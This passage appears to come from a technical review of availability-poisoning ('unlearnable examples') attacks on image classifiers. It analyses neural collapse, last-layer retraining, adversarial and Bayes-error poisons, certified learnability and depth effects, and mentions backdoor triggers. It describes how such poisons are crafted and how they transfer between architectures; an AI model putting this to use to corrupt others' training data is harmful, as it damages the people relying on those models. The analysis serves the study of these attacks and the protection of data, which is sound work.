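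Later work has continued to both separate classes and reduce the variance within them. *MTL-UE* (2025), which describes poisons for networks that learn several tasks at once, does this by regularising embeddings (learned vectors), and reports that the regularisation makes the poison much more robust.

Tight, well-separated classes are not harmful in themselves, though. Networks trained on clean images also develop them late in training, a pattern called neural collapse, and can still classify new images well because those images land near the right clusters. Neither the within-class covariance of the poisoned features nor the class-wise separability of the noise can show whether a poisoned network also places clean test images near the right clusters.

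## Feature collapse and what the poisoned network still learns

Tight clusters alone cannot explain why poisoned networks fail, since clean training produces them too. Researchers use the word "collapse" to mean three different things.

So far, feature collapse has meant that the features of one class concentrate near a single point or direction. For example, late in training, all the poisoned frog images have almost the same feature vector.

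MI-UE is designed to avoid class collapse, in which the features of different classes merge and no final layer can tell those classes apart. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) shows that when some classes have far more training images than others, the average features of all the small classes merge into one vector once the imbalance passes a threshold. CIFAR-10's classes are equally large, and a poisoned network classifies its training images almost perfectly, so the poisoned classes have not merged. The network's features for clean images may still overlap.

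In the third meaning, from *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023), a network gives the same representation to parts of its input that play the same role, such as two patches of grass. The paper tested this on artificial 15-word sentences about vegetables, dairy and meat, where only the order of these three concepts determined the class. When some words were much rarer than others and each class had five training sentences, a simple network reached 45% test accuracy. Adding a normalisation step made the representations of words for the same concept collapse together and raised accuracy to 100%. This kind of collapse goes with good generalisation. In a poisoned dataset, however, the noise takes the role of the grass, so a network could learn to treat all patches of the noise added to frog photographs alike and ignore what the photographs show.

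### Measuring neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the training error had reached zero. The features of each class then shrank towards their mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, about 96 degrees for ten classes. The final layer came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean. Accuracy on test images improved as this happened.

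A common measure of the shrinking, NC1, compares two covariance matrices. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, averaged over all classes. The between-class covariance Σ_B describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, define

NC1 = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where K is the number of classes and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The pseudoinverse Σ_B† inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all other directions.

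Suppose a network has two features, with frogs centred on (2, 0) and ships on (−2, 0), and each feature varies independently around its class mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then Σ_W = diag(0.01, 0.01), Σ_B = diag(4, 0), and NC1 is ½ × 0.01/4 = 0.00125. With a standard deviation of 1, NC1 would be 0.125. Doubling all the features multiplies both covariances by four and leaves NC1 unchanged, so NC1 does not have the scaling problem of the covariance theorem.

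NC1 does not count spread in directions where the class means are the same. If the second feature in the example had a standard deviation of 10, NC1 would still be 0.00125. Ten class means can differ in at most nine directions, so for a ResNet-18 with 512 features, NC1 leaves out at least 503 directions. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) uses a simpler measure that counts every direction. It divides the average variance of two classes by the squared distance between their means. This measure is also 0.00125 in the original example, but rises to 6.25 when the second feature has a standard deviation of 10.

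### Collapse without generalisation

Neural collapse also occurs in networks that have learned nothing about the classes. In their 2021 paper, Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. Networks large enough to memorise these labels still collapsed, although they could only guess on new images. With correct labels, three training algorithms all produced collapse but clearly different test accuracies.

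Their theory treats the features of the training images as free variables that a large network can place anywhere. Under the usual loss with a penalty on large weights, they proved that every minimum has the collapsed arrangement. The model does not include the images themselves, so a large network should collapse on poisoned images simply because it can fit their labels, as it does with clean images or random labels.

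The speed at which networks fit poisoned data could also explain the low within-class covariance that Zhu and colleagues measured on such data in 2026. In their 2023 detection paper, Zhu and colleagues found that networks soon reach 100% training accuracy on poisoned images, even at learning rates too low to fit clean ones. After the same number of passes through the data, a poisoned network may therefore have spent longer in the late phase of training, when features shrink. Comparing networks at equal training loss would test this.

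No one appears to have published a measurement of NC1 for availability poisoning. The closest evidence comes from backdoor attacks, which also teach a network to respond to an added pattern. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes itself as the first work to connect poisoned training data with neural collapse, and reports that a backdoor disturbs the symmetry of the collapsed arrangement.

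*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports feature measurements for CIFAR-10 images with a backdoor trigger. In all ten classes, the features of these images had only 0.4 to 0.9 times the spread of clean images' features. The trigger also moved images closer to the attacker's target class. The average features of the other nine classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's clean mean without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 units from it with the trigger. An added pattern can thus cluster images more tightly than their content does. But a backdoored network still classifies clean images correctly, so these figures cannot explain why availability poisoning makes a network fail.

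### Where clean images land

Galanti and colleagues proved that if the training features of two classes have collapsed, the features of new images from those classes should be tightly clustered too, provided there are enough training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports, however, that the test features of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 do not fully collapse. The theorem also assumes that the new images come from the same distribution as the training images. Poisoning breaks this assumption because the training images carry noise that the clean test images lack.

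If this mismatch is the problem, a poisoned network should generalise well to new images that carry the same kind of noise, and it does. In 2023 tests by Zhu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on EM images classified 10.00% of clean test images and 99.99% of poisoned test images correctly. It also classified 99.98% of the noise patterns correctly with no photograph underneath. The corresponding figures for AR were 13.63%, 99.98% and 100%, so both networks had learned to recognise the noise.

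The two-feature example can show why collapse during training does not reveal where the network will place clean images in feature space. The first feature responds to image content and the second to the perturbation. Each still has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the final layer assigns each image to the class with the nearest training mean. The table compares four networks, and in each one the position of clean ships is the mirror image of the position of clean frogs.

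| What the network has learned | Training frogs | Clean frogs | NC1 in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.00125 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Perturbation only | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0.00125 | 50% | 50% |
| Perturbation and a little content | (0.2, 2) | (0.2, 0) | 0.00124 | 58% | 98% |
| Perturbation that resembles ships, and a little content | (0.2, 2) | (0.2, −2) | 0.00124 | about 0% | about 100% |

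NC1 is nearly the same in all four cases, but clean accuracy ranges from 0% to 100%. In the third network, the content feature still separates clean frogs from clean ships, but the final layer gives it a tenth of the weight it gives the perturbation feature. Small random variations in the perturbation feature therefore outweigh the content feature. In the fourth network, clean frogs form a tight cluster close to where the poisoned ships were and far from the poisoned frogs.

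The last column shows how to tell a network that has learned no content from one that has learned some but does not use it. Someone with clean, labelled images can keep the feature extractor g and fit a new final layer h.

### Retraining only the last layer

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran this test in their 2023 paper. They trained a ResNet-18 on each poison for 60 passes through the data and saved the network after every pass. They froze each saved feature extractor, fitted a new linear classifier to its features for 5,000 clean training images, and measured accuracy on the clean test set. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly initialized ResNet-18, whose features gave 35.97% accuracy. Only scores well above this suggest that a network learned something about images during training.

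| Training data | Accuracy with original final layer | Best accuracy with new final layer | Gain over random features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP (targeted) | 7.96% | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| Class-wide random noise | 10.03% | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| AR | 13.77% | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 15.35% | 47.70% | +11.73 |
| Synthetic patches | 25.75% | 43.31% | +7.34 |
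| REM | 26.86% | 41.02% | +5.05 |
| EM | 24.56% | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| Class-wide EM | 14.49% | 34.09% | −1.88 |

Networks trained on several of the poisons therefore do learn something about images. Those trained on AP have the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table but the most useful features. Those trained on EM and related poisons learn features that are hardly better than random ones.

The AP result also helps answer a question the mutual information account leaves open, which is how much a poisoned network's features for clean images still reveal about the label. By Fano's inequality, a classifier that is right 69.99% of the time must have features that carry at least 1.03 of the 2.30 nats needed to identify the class. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.24 nats for random features. AP's 7.96% accuracy therefore comes from the original final layer assigning the features to the wrong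 classes, not from a lack of information in them.

A low score proves less, because the network may have learned information that a linear classifier can't use. The small gains for EM and REM may also be partly luck, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compare the best of 60 saved networks with a single random one. They argue that every poisoned network learned something useful, because all of them had a lower test loss after retraining than the random network's 2.379. But assigning equal probability to all ten classes also gives a lower loss, 2.303. The random network's high loss must partly reflect confident mistakes, so beating it is weak evidence of useful features.

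What a poison prevents a network from learning depends on the network's architecture as well as the images. AP left useful features in all four networks tested. With AR, the features of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, were barely better than random, while those of GoogLeNet, also convolutional, were eight points worse. A vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, retained useful features under every poison. Even with EM, it reached 49.57% after retraining, compared with 37.40% for a randomly initialised ViT.

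Feature quality also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, features from AP-trained networks reached 87.06%, compared with 32.05% for random features. Features from networks trained on EM or either of the class-wide poisons tested there did worse than random features.

Retraining is useful for diagnosis but a poor way to get around the poison. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 and reached 82.30% accuracy. Someone with 5,000 clean images would probably do better to train on those alone than to build on an AP-poisoned feature extractor. The retraining result matters more for data owners who hope their pictures will leave no usable trace in a network.

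### Learned early, then lost

The table gives the best score from any point in training, which for most poisons comes early. With AR and class-wide random noise, a new final layer works well on features from the first few passes through the training data, but worse and worse on features from later passes. These networks learn about image content and then lose much of what they learned. With AP and NTGA, the features become more useful as training continues, although accuracy with the original final layer stays low.

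In a 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues showed a similar loss without retraining. They compared the final accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 with the peak accuracy reached under four learning rates. The final accuracy was 11.02% and the peak 79.30% for class-wide random noise, and 17.18% and 65.70% for AR. EM peaked at only 40.80%, so the EM-trained networks never learned much about images.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that features of the synthetic noise gradually corrupt the network. Feature collapse may contribute, because it removes differences between images of the same class. If the noise already identifies the class, the network can discard image content along with those differences without raising its training loss. Testing this would require measuring both NC1 and the accuracy of a new final layer throughout training.

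AP behaves differently, probably because its noise has some meaning to a network that classifies clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the attack changes features that classifiers use, so a network that keeps learning the noise also keeps learning something about images.

### Real features with the wrong labels

This explanation of AP goes back to research on ordinary adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that images contain "non-robust" features, patterns that help identify a class but that a small perturbation can change. The paper tested this by perturbing images towards another class and labelling them as that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet a network trained on these images did well on unmodified test images. It must have learned from the features the perturbations had added.

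AP uses the same kind of perturbation but keeps the original labels. If the poisoner perturbs a dog photograph towards "cat", the result contains cat features but still has the label "dog". Fowl and colleagues propose that the victim network learns to associate these cat features with the label "dog", and then classifies clean cat photographs as dogs.

Their results closely fit this account. When they perturbed every class towards one chosen other class, the victim made the matching mistakes on clean test images, even though a different network had produced the noise. A network that has learned cat features under the label "dog" reliably labels clean cats as dogs. This explains the below-chance accuracy, which an ordinary shortcut would not explain. The victim's 6.16% accuracy on the clean originals of its training images fits the same explanation.

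The relabelling experiment by Fowl and colleagues supports this account, because training on labels from the network that crafted the noise raised test accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. That is still 19 points below clean training, so the perturbations do not contain everything a network normally learns. Fitting a new final layer, which corrects the labels after training, gives a similar accuracy of 69.99%.

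Their experiments also gave evidence against two other explanations. One is that perturbed images are harmful simply because they look unnatural to a network. Random noise also makes images unnatural, but it left accuracy at 90.52%. The other is that the new labels help by revealing the crafting network's class boundaries, regardless of what the images contain. When the crafting network labeled SVHN images instead, a victim trained on them did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the content of the perturbed images matters.

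Misleading features alone are not enough to prevent learning. On the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes, a ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy with clean data, 36.63% with untargeted AP, and 1.45% when every class had its own target. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations push images towards a small number of classes. Many differently labelled images then have similar features, so those features barely predict the label and the victim network does not rely on them. The noise in AP must therefore predict the training label, as in any other shortcut. AP is unusual because clean images of another class contain the same pattern.

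## Bayes error: making labels unpredictable

The poisons discussed so far add noise that helps a network predict the training labels. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, instead add noise that moves images of different classes towards each other, to make the labels harder to predict even from the poisoned images. They measure this difficulty by the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can reach on a given distribution.

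### The error no classifier can avoid

If p(c|x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c, the best possible classifier always picks the most probable class. The Bayes error is therefore

the average over x of 1 − max_c p(c|x).

Suppose frogs and ships are equally common, and a network has a single feature. In each class the feature follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for frogs and −1 for ships. An image with the value 1 is a frog with probability 0.88, and an image with the value 0 is equally likely to be either. The best classifier labels an image a frog whenever the value is positive. It gets 15.9% of images wrong, and neither more data nor a better training algorithm can reduce that error rate.

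A poisoner moves the centre of the frog class and places the centre of the ship class at the mirror-image position. The victim learns the best rule for the poisoned data and applies it to clean images.

| Centre of poisoned frogs | Bayes error of poisoned data | Clean error of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (no poison) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| +0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% (guessing) |
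| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 84.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that raising the Bayes error must make the data less learnable, because the Bayes error limits the performance of any model. This is true if the test images carry the same poison. But the victim of availability poisoning is tested on clean images, and the poisoner cannot change their Bayes error. The Bayes error of the training data almost doubles whether the frogs are at +0.5 or −0.5, yet the victim still learns the ideal rule for clean images in the first case and gets 84.1% of them wrong in the second.

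The example assumes unlimited training data. A large network trained on a finite dataset may memorise conflicting labels instead of averaging over them, which could cause harm that the example doesn't cover. This harm would come from how networks train and does not follow from the definition of Bayes error.

### Letting the neighbours vote

For photographs, p(c|x) is unknown and can't be estimated by counting labels, because almost every image occurs only once. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it from similar images. They turn each image into a feature vector with a ResNet-18. For each image x, they give every other image the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between its vector and that of x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The estimate of p(c|x) is class c's share of the total weight. The estimated Bayes error is 1 minus the largest class share, averaged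 over all images.

For example, suppose a frog image has two frog neighbours with weights 0.9 and 0.6, and one ship neighbour with weight 0.5. Frogs hold 75% of the weight, so the image contributes 0.25 to the average. If the poisoner moves the image until the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, each class holds half the weight and the contribution rises to 0.5. If the poisoner moves it further, until the ship holds 80%, the contribution drops to 0.2, because the formula uses only the largest share and ignores the image's own label. The method therefore favours positions between classes, whereas targeted AP is meant to move an image all the way into another class.

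The poisoner raises the estimated Bayes error by gradient ascent, changing each colour value by at most the usual 8/255. In a toy dataset of two interlocking half circles, most points moved towards the other class, though not always as far as the limit allowed. For CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

The second figure measures how well nearest-neighbour voting works in one network's feature space, and is unlikely to be the true Bayes error of the poisoned images. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, including a person looking at the images. People hardly notice changes of 8/255, so the poisoning would not make them mislabel a quarter of the images.

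The estimate also depends on σ. With ten equally common classes, a very large σ gives all images the same weight, and the estimate approaches 0.9 for any dataset. A very small σ gives nearly all the weight to the nearest neighbour, so the estimate approaches zero even if the classes overlap completely. Halving every distance has the same effect as doubling σ, so noise that only drew all the features closer together would raise the estimate without making any label harder to predict.

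### What the proofs guarantee

Zhang and colleagues first prove that their estimate approaches the true Bayes error. They limit the difference between the two to

2|Y| ( C₂σ² + C₁ / √(nσ^d) ),

where |Y| is the number of classes, n the number of images, d the number of features, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The estimate works well in one dimension. For two overlapping bell curves with their tails cut off, it gave 0.1426, and the exact value is 0.1427. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18, however, keeping the second term small would take impossibly many images, the same obstacle that direct estimates of mutual information face.

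The conditions on the weighting function also contradict each other as printed. The weights must integrate to 1 and concentrate on ever closer neighbours, so their peak must grow without limit. But another condition caps the peak. Textbook versions of the result avoid the contradiction, so it is probably a fixable mistake.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the images are independent samples from a distribution. After the optimisation, each poisoned image depends on all the others, and the poisoner has chosen them to make the estimate high. Part of the rise from 0.0565 to 0.2453 could therefore be estimation error produced by the optimisation.

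The word "provably" in the title comes from the second theorem, which states that gradient ascent with small enough steps never lowers the estimate. This is a weak guarantee, since leaving every image unchanged would also meet it, and the proof has a gap. The underlying lemma applies only if the gradient changes smoothly, but the proof shows only that the estimate changes at a limited rate. The gradient jumps wherever two classes tie for the largest share, and the method pushes the images toward such ties. A poisoner can get around the gap by keeping the best version found so far. Even then, the guarantee concerns the estimate for the training data and puts no limit on the victim's clean accuracy.

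### When half the data is clean

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems, especially those that mix clean and poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with half of the images poisoned, and also on the clean half alone.

| Training data | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full clean set | 95.12% |
| Clean half alone | 91.16% |
| Clean half plus EM images | 92.51% |
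| Clean half plus images with raised Bayes error | 69.68% |
| Only images with raised Bayes error | 28.12% |

Training on the clean half alone is the right control, because it separates harm caused by the poison from the effect of having less data. Adding EM images slightly helped the network. Adding the new poison lowered accuracy by 21.5 points, so the victim would have done better without those images. Most other poisons lose their effect when the victim also has clean data.

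A plausible reason is that shortcuts do not conflict with clean images, since a network can rely on the noise where it is present and on the picture where it is not. A poisoned frog that lies among clean ships, however, conflicts with the clean data. Suppose the poisoner in the one-feature example swaps the classes in half of the data, so that poisoned frogs are centred on −1 and poisoned ships on +1. Each half alone has a Bayes error of 15.9%, but in the mixture every value of the feature is equally likely to come from a frog or a ship, so the Bayes error is 50%.

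When the training data mixes clean and poisoned images, its Bayes error does limit what the victim can learn about clean images, provided the network cannot tell which images are poisoned. The account is therefore more convincing for mixtures than for fully poisoned data. However, the method is harder to apply to mixtures. In the formula for mixtures, the clean images count in the vote but the poisoner cannot change them, so the poisoner must choose the noise based on them. Someone uploading holiday photographs does not know which other pictures the victim will collect, and would have to use similar ones instead.

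When all the training data is poisoned, the estimated Bayes error is 24.5%, but the victim misclassifies 71.9% of clean images. If unpredictable labels were the only cause, a victim that learned the best rule for the poisoned data should still classify about three in four similar images correctly. Something else must add to the error, such as a consistent shift towards the wrong classes or noise that the network has learned to rely on.

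Noise made with ResNet-18 features also lowered the accuracy of other networks, from 95.12% to 29.86% for ResNet-34, from 95.06% to 25.89% for DenseNet-121, from 93.30% to 30.54% for MobileNet v2 and from 91.70% to 18.14% for VGG-19. A true rise in Bayes error would affect every architecture, so these results fit the account. They are not strong evidence for it, because shortcut poisons also transfer between convolutional networks.

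### Opposite errors, similar damage

Separable poisons instead make the training labels more predictable. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues measured 99.99% accuracy on new images with EM noise. No classifier can have an error below the Bayes error, so the Bayes error of EM data is at most about 0.01%. By the same reasoning, it is at most 0.02% for AR. Yet in the 2026 measurements, both poisons left a ResNet-18 with lower clean accuracy than the 28.12% that Zhang and colleagues report for their own poison. Poisoning therefore does not require a high Bayes error, and the one-feature example shows that a high Bayes error is not sufficient either.

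The two results are consistent once we specify the distribution on which each error is measured. EM lowers the Bayes error of the poisoned images, Zhang and colleagues try to raise it, and both leave the Bayes error of clean images unchanged. The harm to the victim is a third quantity, the error on clean images of a rule learned from poisoned ones. Such a rule can misclassify clean images because it depends on noise that they lack, or because conflicting examples have blurred or reversed it.

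Whether the new poison works by the second route is less certain. The poisoner uses each image's label to choose its noise, so the noise may reveal the label. A frog picture with ship-like noise is recognisable as that combination, and a network could learn to label it a frog. If so, the true Bayes error could have stayed low while the estimate rose.

Someone could test this by poisoning the whole training set, training a network on four fifths of it and testing the network on the remaining fifth. If the Bayes error is about 25%, no network can reliably score much above 75% on those images. A score near 100% would mean that the labels are still easy to predict and the method has produced another shortcut. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on clean test images, but their mixture result is evidence against an ordinary shortcut, which would have left the clean half usable.

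### Certifying a limit on accuracy

Even a large measured drop in accuracy applies only to the networks that someone trained. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) took a ResNet-18 trained on EM images and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set, while keeping the total change in its weights small. Its clean accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. Much of that gain may have come from the clean images, since Fowl and colleagues reached about the same accuracy by training from scratch on a clean tenth of the data. But the result shows that an accurate network's weights can be very close to those of a network trained on poisoned images.

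Wang and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on accuracy. They define the true learnability of a poisoned dataset as the highest clean accuracy of any network that a learner could select after training on it. Nobody can search all possible weights, so they restrict the set. The poisoner trains a surrogate network with weights θ̂, and the certificate covers networks of the same architecture with weights

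θ̂ + υ + Gaussian noise, where ‖υ‖ ≤ η.

The noise has standard deviation σ in every weight, and the vector υ can be any shift of the centre up to length η. The resulting bound is called the certified (q, η)-learnability. Whichever shift an attacker chooses, at least a fraction q of the noisy networks around the new centre should have clean accuracy below the bound.

The poisoner can check this without trying every shift, because moving the centre of a Gaussian changes the probability of any event by a limited amount. If the bound is to hold for a share q around every shifted centre, it is enough that it holds for a share

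Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

around the original one, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For q = 0.9 and η = σ, this share is 98.9%. The poisoner samples many noisy copies of the surrogate, measures their clean accuracy and reads off the corresponding percentile, with an allowance for sampling error. For η = 3σ the share is 99.999%, and confirming it would take hundreds of thousands of copies, so the shift cannot be large compared with the noise.

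Such a bound is a stronger claim than a measured drop because it covers networks that nobody has trained, including those an attacker could reach by deliberately making a small change to the weights. It holds for any training algorithm, provided the weights end up near θ̂. This condition is its main limitation, because someone who starts from different random weights will probably end up far from θ̂. Even reordering a network's internal channels moves its weights a long way without changing its predictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they can certify are only a subset of those that real attackers might train.

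A certificate can also be low simply because enough random noise in the weights reduces any network to guessing, even one trained on clean data. Wang and colleagues therefore train the surrogate to tolerate noise, which gives the search a better chance of finding accurate networks. This tends to raise the certified value and bring it closer to the true learnability.

They also designed a poison to lower the certificate. Compared with earlier poisons, it reduced certified learnability by up to 18.9% on ImageNet and the measured accuracy of networks with perturbed weights by up to 54.4% on CIFAR-100. Neither figure is a limit on the accuracy of every network trained on the data.

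*UTOPIA* (2026) derives a related certificate for tabular data and links it to the shortcut account. The theory uses a linear classifier w·x and assumes that the clean features and the poison lie in orthogonal directions, so that training adjusts the weights for each separately. A dominant poison then keeps the weights on the clean features small, within a limit given by a formula. The accuracy bound applies to a classifier with random noise in its weights, because the noise can outweigh weights that are too small. Without the noise, small weights would do no harm on clean data that has no component in the poison's directions, since dividing all of them by 100 would leave the sign of w·x, and so every prediction, unchanged.

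## Shallow and deep networks compared

Networks trained on the same poisoned dataset can lose very different amounts of accuracy, even though the dataset's Bayes error is the same for all of them. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 poisoned with AR noise reaches only 17.41% accuracy on clean images. A three-layer fully connected network trained on the same poisoned data reaches 62.02%, almost the same as the 62.12% it reaches when trained on clean data. Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute such differences to depth, arguing that deeper networks lose more of the mutual information between clean and poisoned features and therefore lose more accuracy.

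The table shows their results for EM and MI-UE. The two-layer and three-layer networks are fully connected, LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from 1998, and the three vision transformers (ViT) have 12, 24 and 32 layers.

| Network | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, EM | MI gap, EM | Accuracy, MI-UE | MI gap, MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39.13% | 32.09% | 0.037 | 36.60% | 0.038 |
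| Two-layer | 56.15% | 32.50% | 0.045 | 17.82% | 0.058 |
| Three-layer | 62.41% | 29.63% | 0.048 | 11.43% | 0.069 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 0.058 | 10.01% | 0.133 |
| VGG-11 | 91.44% | 26.34% | 0.072 | 10.98% | 0.159 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 0.072 | 9.95% | 0.215 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.63% | 23.96% | 0.075 | 9.97% | 0.221 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.16% | 23.57% | 0.079 | 9.98% | 0.228 |
| ResNet-101 | 95.43% | 23.75% | 0.088 | 9.99% | 0.240 |
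| ResNet-152 | 95.55% | 23.32% | 0.089 | 9.90% | 0.270 |
| ViT-Base | 90.92% | 27.35% | 0.075 | 15.51% | 0.195 |
| ViT-Large | 91.35% | 26.26% | 0.085 | 14.43% | 0.200 |
| ViT-Huge | 91.93% | 25.87% | 0.090 | 13.78% | 0.209 |

From the linear model to ResNet-18, the accuracy gap for EM grows from 7.04 to 70.28 points, while its MI gap roughly doubles. For MI-UE, the accuracy gap grows from 2.53 to 84.50 points, and the MI gap grows from 0.038 to 0.215.

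### How much of the gap is clean accuracy

Most of the growth in EM's accuracy gap comes from better performance on clean data. The gap widens by 63.24 points between the linear model and ResNet-18, with clean accuracy rising by 55.32 points and accuracy after poisoning falling by only 7.92. The linear model's clean accuracy is 39%, so poisoning cannot lower it by more than 39 points.

A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a poison removes, which is the accuracy gap divided by the difference between clean accuracy and 10%. By this measure, MI-UE removes 9% from the linear model, 83% from the two-layer network, 97% from the three-layer network and 100% from LeNet-5. EM removes 24%, 51%, 63% and 77% from the same four models, then 80% from VGG-11 and 83% from ResNet-18. The share removed depends on network type, but most of the increase occurs by LeNet-5, which has only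 five layers of weights.

The corrected measure also supports the mutual information account. Zhu and colleagues give both gaps for four poisons (EM, REM, GUE and MI-UE) on each of the five networks from two-layer to ResNet-18. Across these twenty combinations, the rank correlation between the MI gap and the share of accuracy lost is 0.92, or 0.95 without MI-UE, the poison designed to lower mutual information. These correlations are not in the paper but were calculated from its published figures. The relationship is much closer than it is among different poisons on a single ResNet-18. However, the twenty points are not independent, since each network and each poison appears several times. Both quantities could also depend on a third, such as how well a network fits the noise.

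### Separating depth from everything else

The networks further down the table differ in more than depth. LeNet-5 replaces full connections with convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position, and ResNet-18 adds connections that skip over layers. Any of these changes could make a network more vulnerable.

The ResNet series is a better test because its networks have more similar architectures. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, MI-UE's accuracy gap rises by 1.15 points, of which 1.10 come from higher clean accuracy. Accuracy after poisoning is at chance throughout, so it could hardly fall further. Only the estimated MI gap changes much, growing by a quarter.

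EM is more informative here because it leaves ResNet-18 with 24.17% accuracy, well above chance. Its MI gap grows by 23% between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, but accuracy falls by only 0.85 points. REM shows the largest accuracy drop of the four poisons, from 22.94% to 20.75%. GUE's two measures briefly move in opposite directions between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, where its MI gap rises from 0.128 to 0.137 while its accuracy gap shrinks from 82.61 to 82.17 points.

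Even the networks in this series differ in block type and number of features as well as depth. In the standard designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use one kind of block and produce 512 features, while the three larger networks use another and produce 2,048. Sliced mutual information depends on how features spread over the available directions, so the increase to 2,048 could change the estimate even if the features were equally informative.

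The vision transformer results support the depth claim somewhat better. Accuracy falls by 1.1 to 1.7 points from ViT-Base to ViT-Huge under all four poisons. But the larger models are also wider, and these drops are small compared with the variation elsewhere in the paper. For example, Zhu and colleagues report 11.43% accuracy for the three-layer network trained on MI-UE in one table and 14.16% in another.

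On other datasets, accuracy shows no steady trend with depth. On CIFAR-100, eight of the nine poisons leave ResNet-50 with slightly higher accuracy than ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues tested their synthetic patches on the ImageNet subset and measured accuracies of 10.7% for VGG-11, 11.0% for ResNet-18, 10.8% for ResNet-50 and 14.7% for DenseNet-121, the deepest of the four.

DenseNet-121 was a more striking exception in the 2023 detection paper by Zhu and colleagues. It reached 82.51% accuracy when trained on AR and 80.63% on class-wide random noise, while the much shallower VGG-16 fell to 14.29% and 10.32%. In the 2026 paper, DenseNet-121 reached only 16.50% on AR. The two papers used different initial learning rates (0.1 and 0.5) and different numbers of passes through the data (100 and 200). Whatever the cause of the difference, the 2023 result shows that AR does not always prevent a network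 as deep as DenseNet-121 from learning.

### Amplification

Zhu and colleagues explain the depth effect through the feature extractor g. A linear model has none, so its features are the pixels, and I(Z, Z') equals I(X, X'). The poisoner can change each colour value by at most 8/255, which they argue severely limits the loss of information. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the change from the layer before, so a tiny change in the pixels can become a large change in the features.

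ResNet-152 is barely more vulnerable than ResNet-18, so real networks do not enlarge the perturbation by a constant factor at every layer. If each layer enlarged it by 10%, it would grow by a factor of 1.21 after two layers, 5.6 after 18, and about two million after 152. Normalisation layers keep rescaling the features, and the rate of amplification may differ between layers.

Amplification alone also does not destroy information, since multiplying all features by the same number leaves mutual information unchanged. Frog images become harder to tell apart only if the network increases the effect of the noise relative to the differences between the images.

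Depth does not amplify every small change to an image. In the linear model, where the features are raw pixels, the four poisons have MI gaps between 0.0372 and 0.0378. Random noise drawn separately for each image has an MI gap of 0.0375 in a ResNet-18, so the eighteen layers do not visibly widen the gap. The designed poisons have larger gaps in the same architecture, which suggests that a network mainly amplifies patterns it has learned to use. If so, amplification is part of how a deep network takes a shortcut and is consistent with the shortcut account.

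An experiment could separate the two ideas by passing the same EM images through two ResNet-18s, one trained on clean data and one on EM data. If depth alone causes the amplification, the estimated information should fall in both networks. If it falls only in the network trained on EM data, then what that network learned causes the amplification. AP would be a poor choice for this test, because its noise is designed to have a large effect on a network trained on clean data.

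The pixel limit also restricts information loss less than the argument implies. A poisoner could round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 17. No value would change by more than 8, but only 16 of the 256 possible values would remain, so each could carry at most 4 bits instead of 8. The frog would still be easy to recognise, so the limit preserves a picture's coarse content better than the amount of information in it.

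Another explanation for the linear model's near-identical MI gaps is that g does nothing, so the estimate compares the clean and poisoned images directly, without involving the trained model. Yet the four poisons lower the linear model's accuracy by different amounts, from 2.53 points for MI-UE to 7.04 for EM. These differences arise in h, which the estimate leaves out. Comparing each network's ten class scores would include h and give every architecture the same number of dimensions.

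### The data-processing inequality

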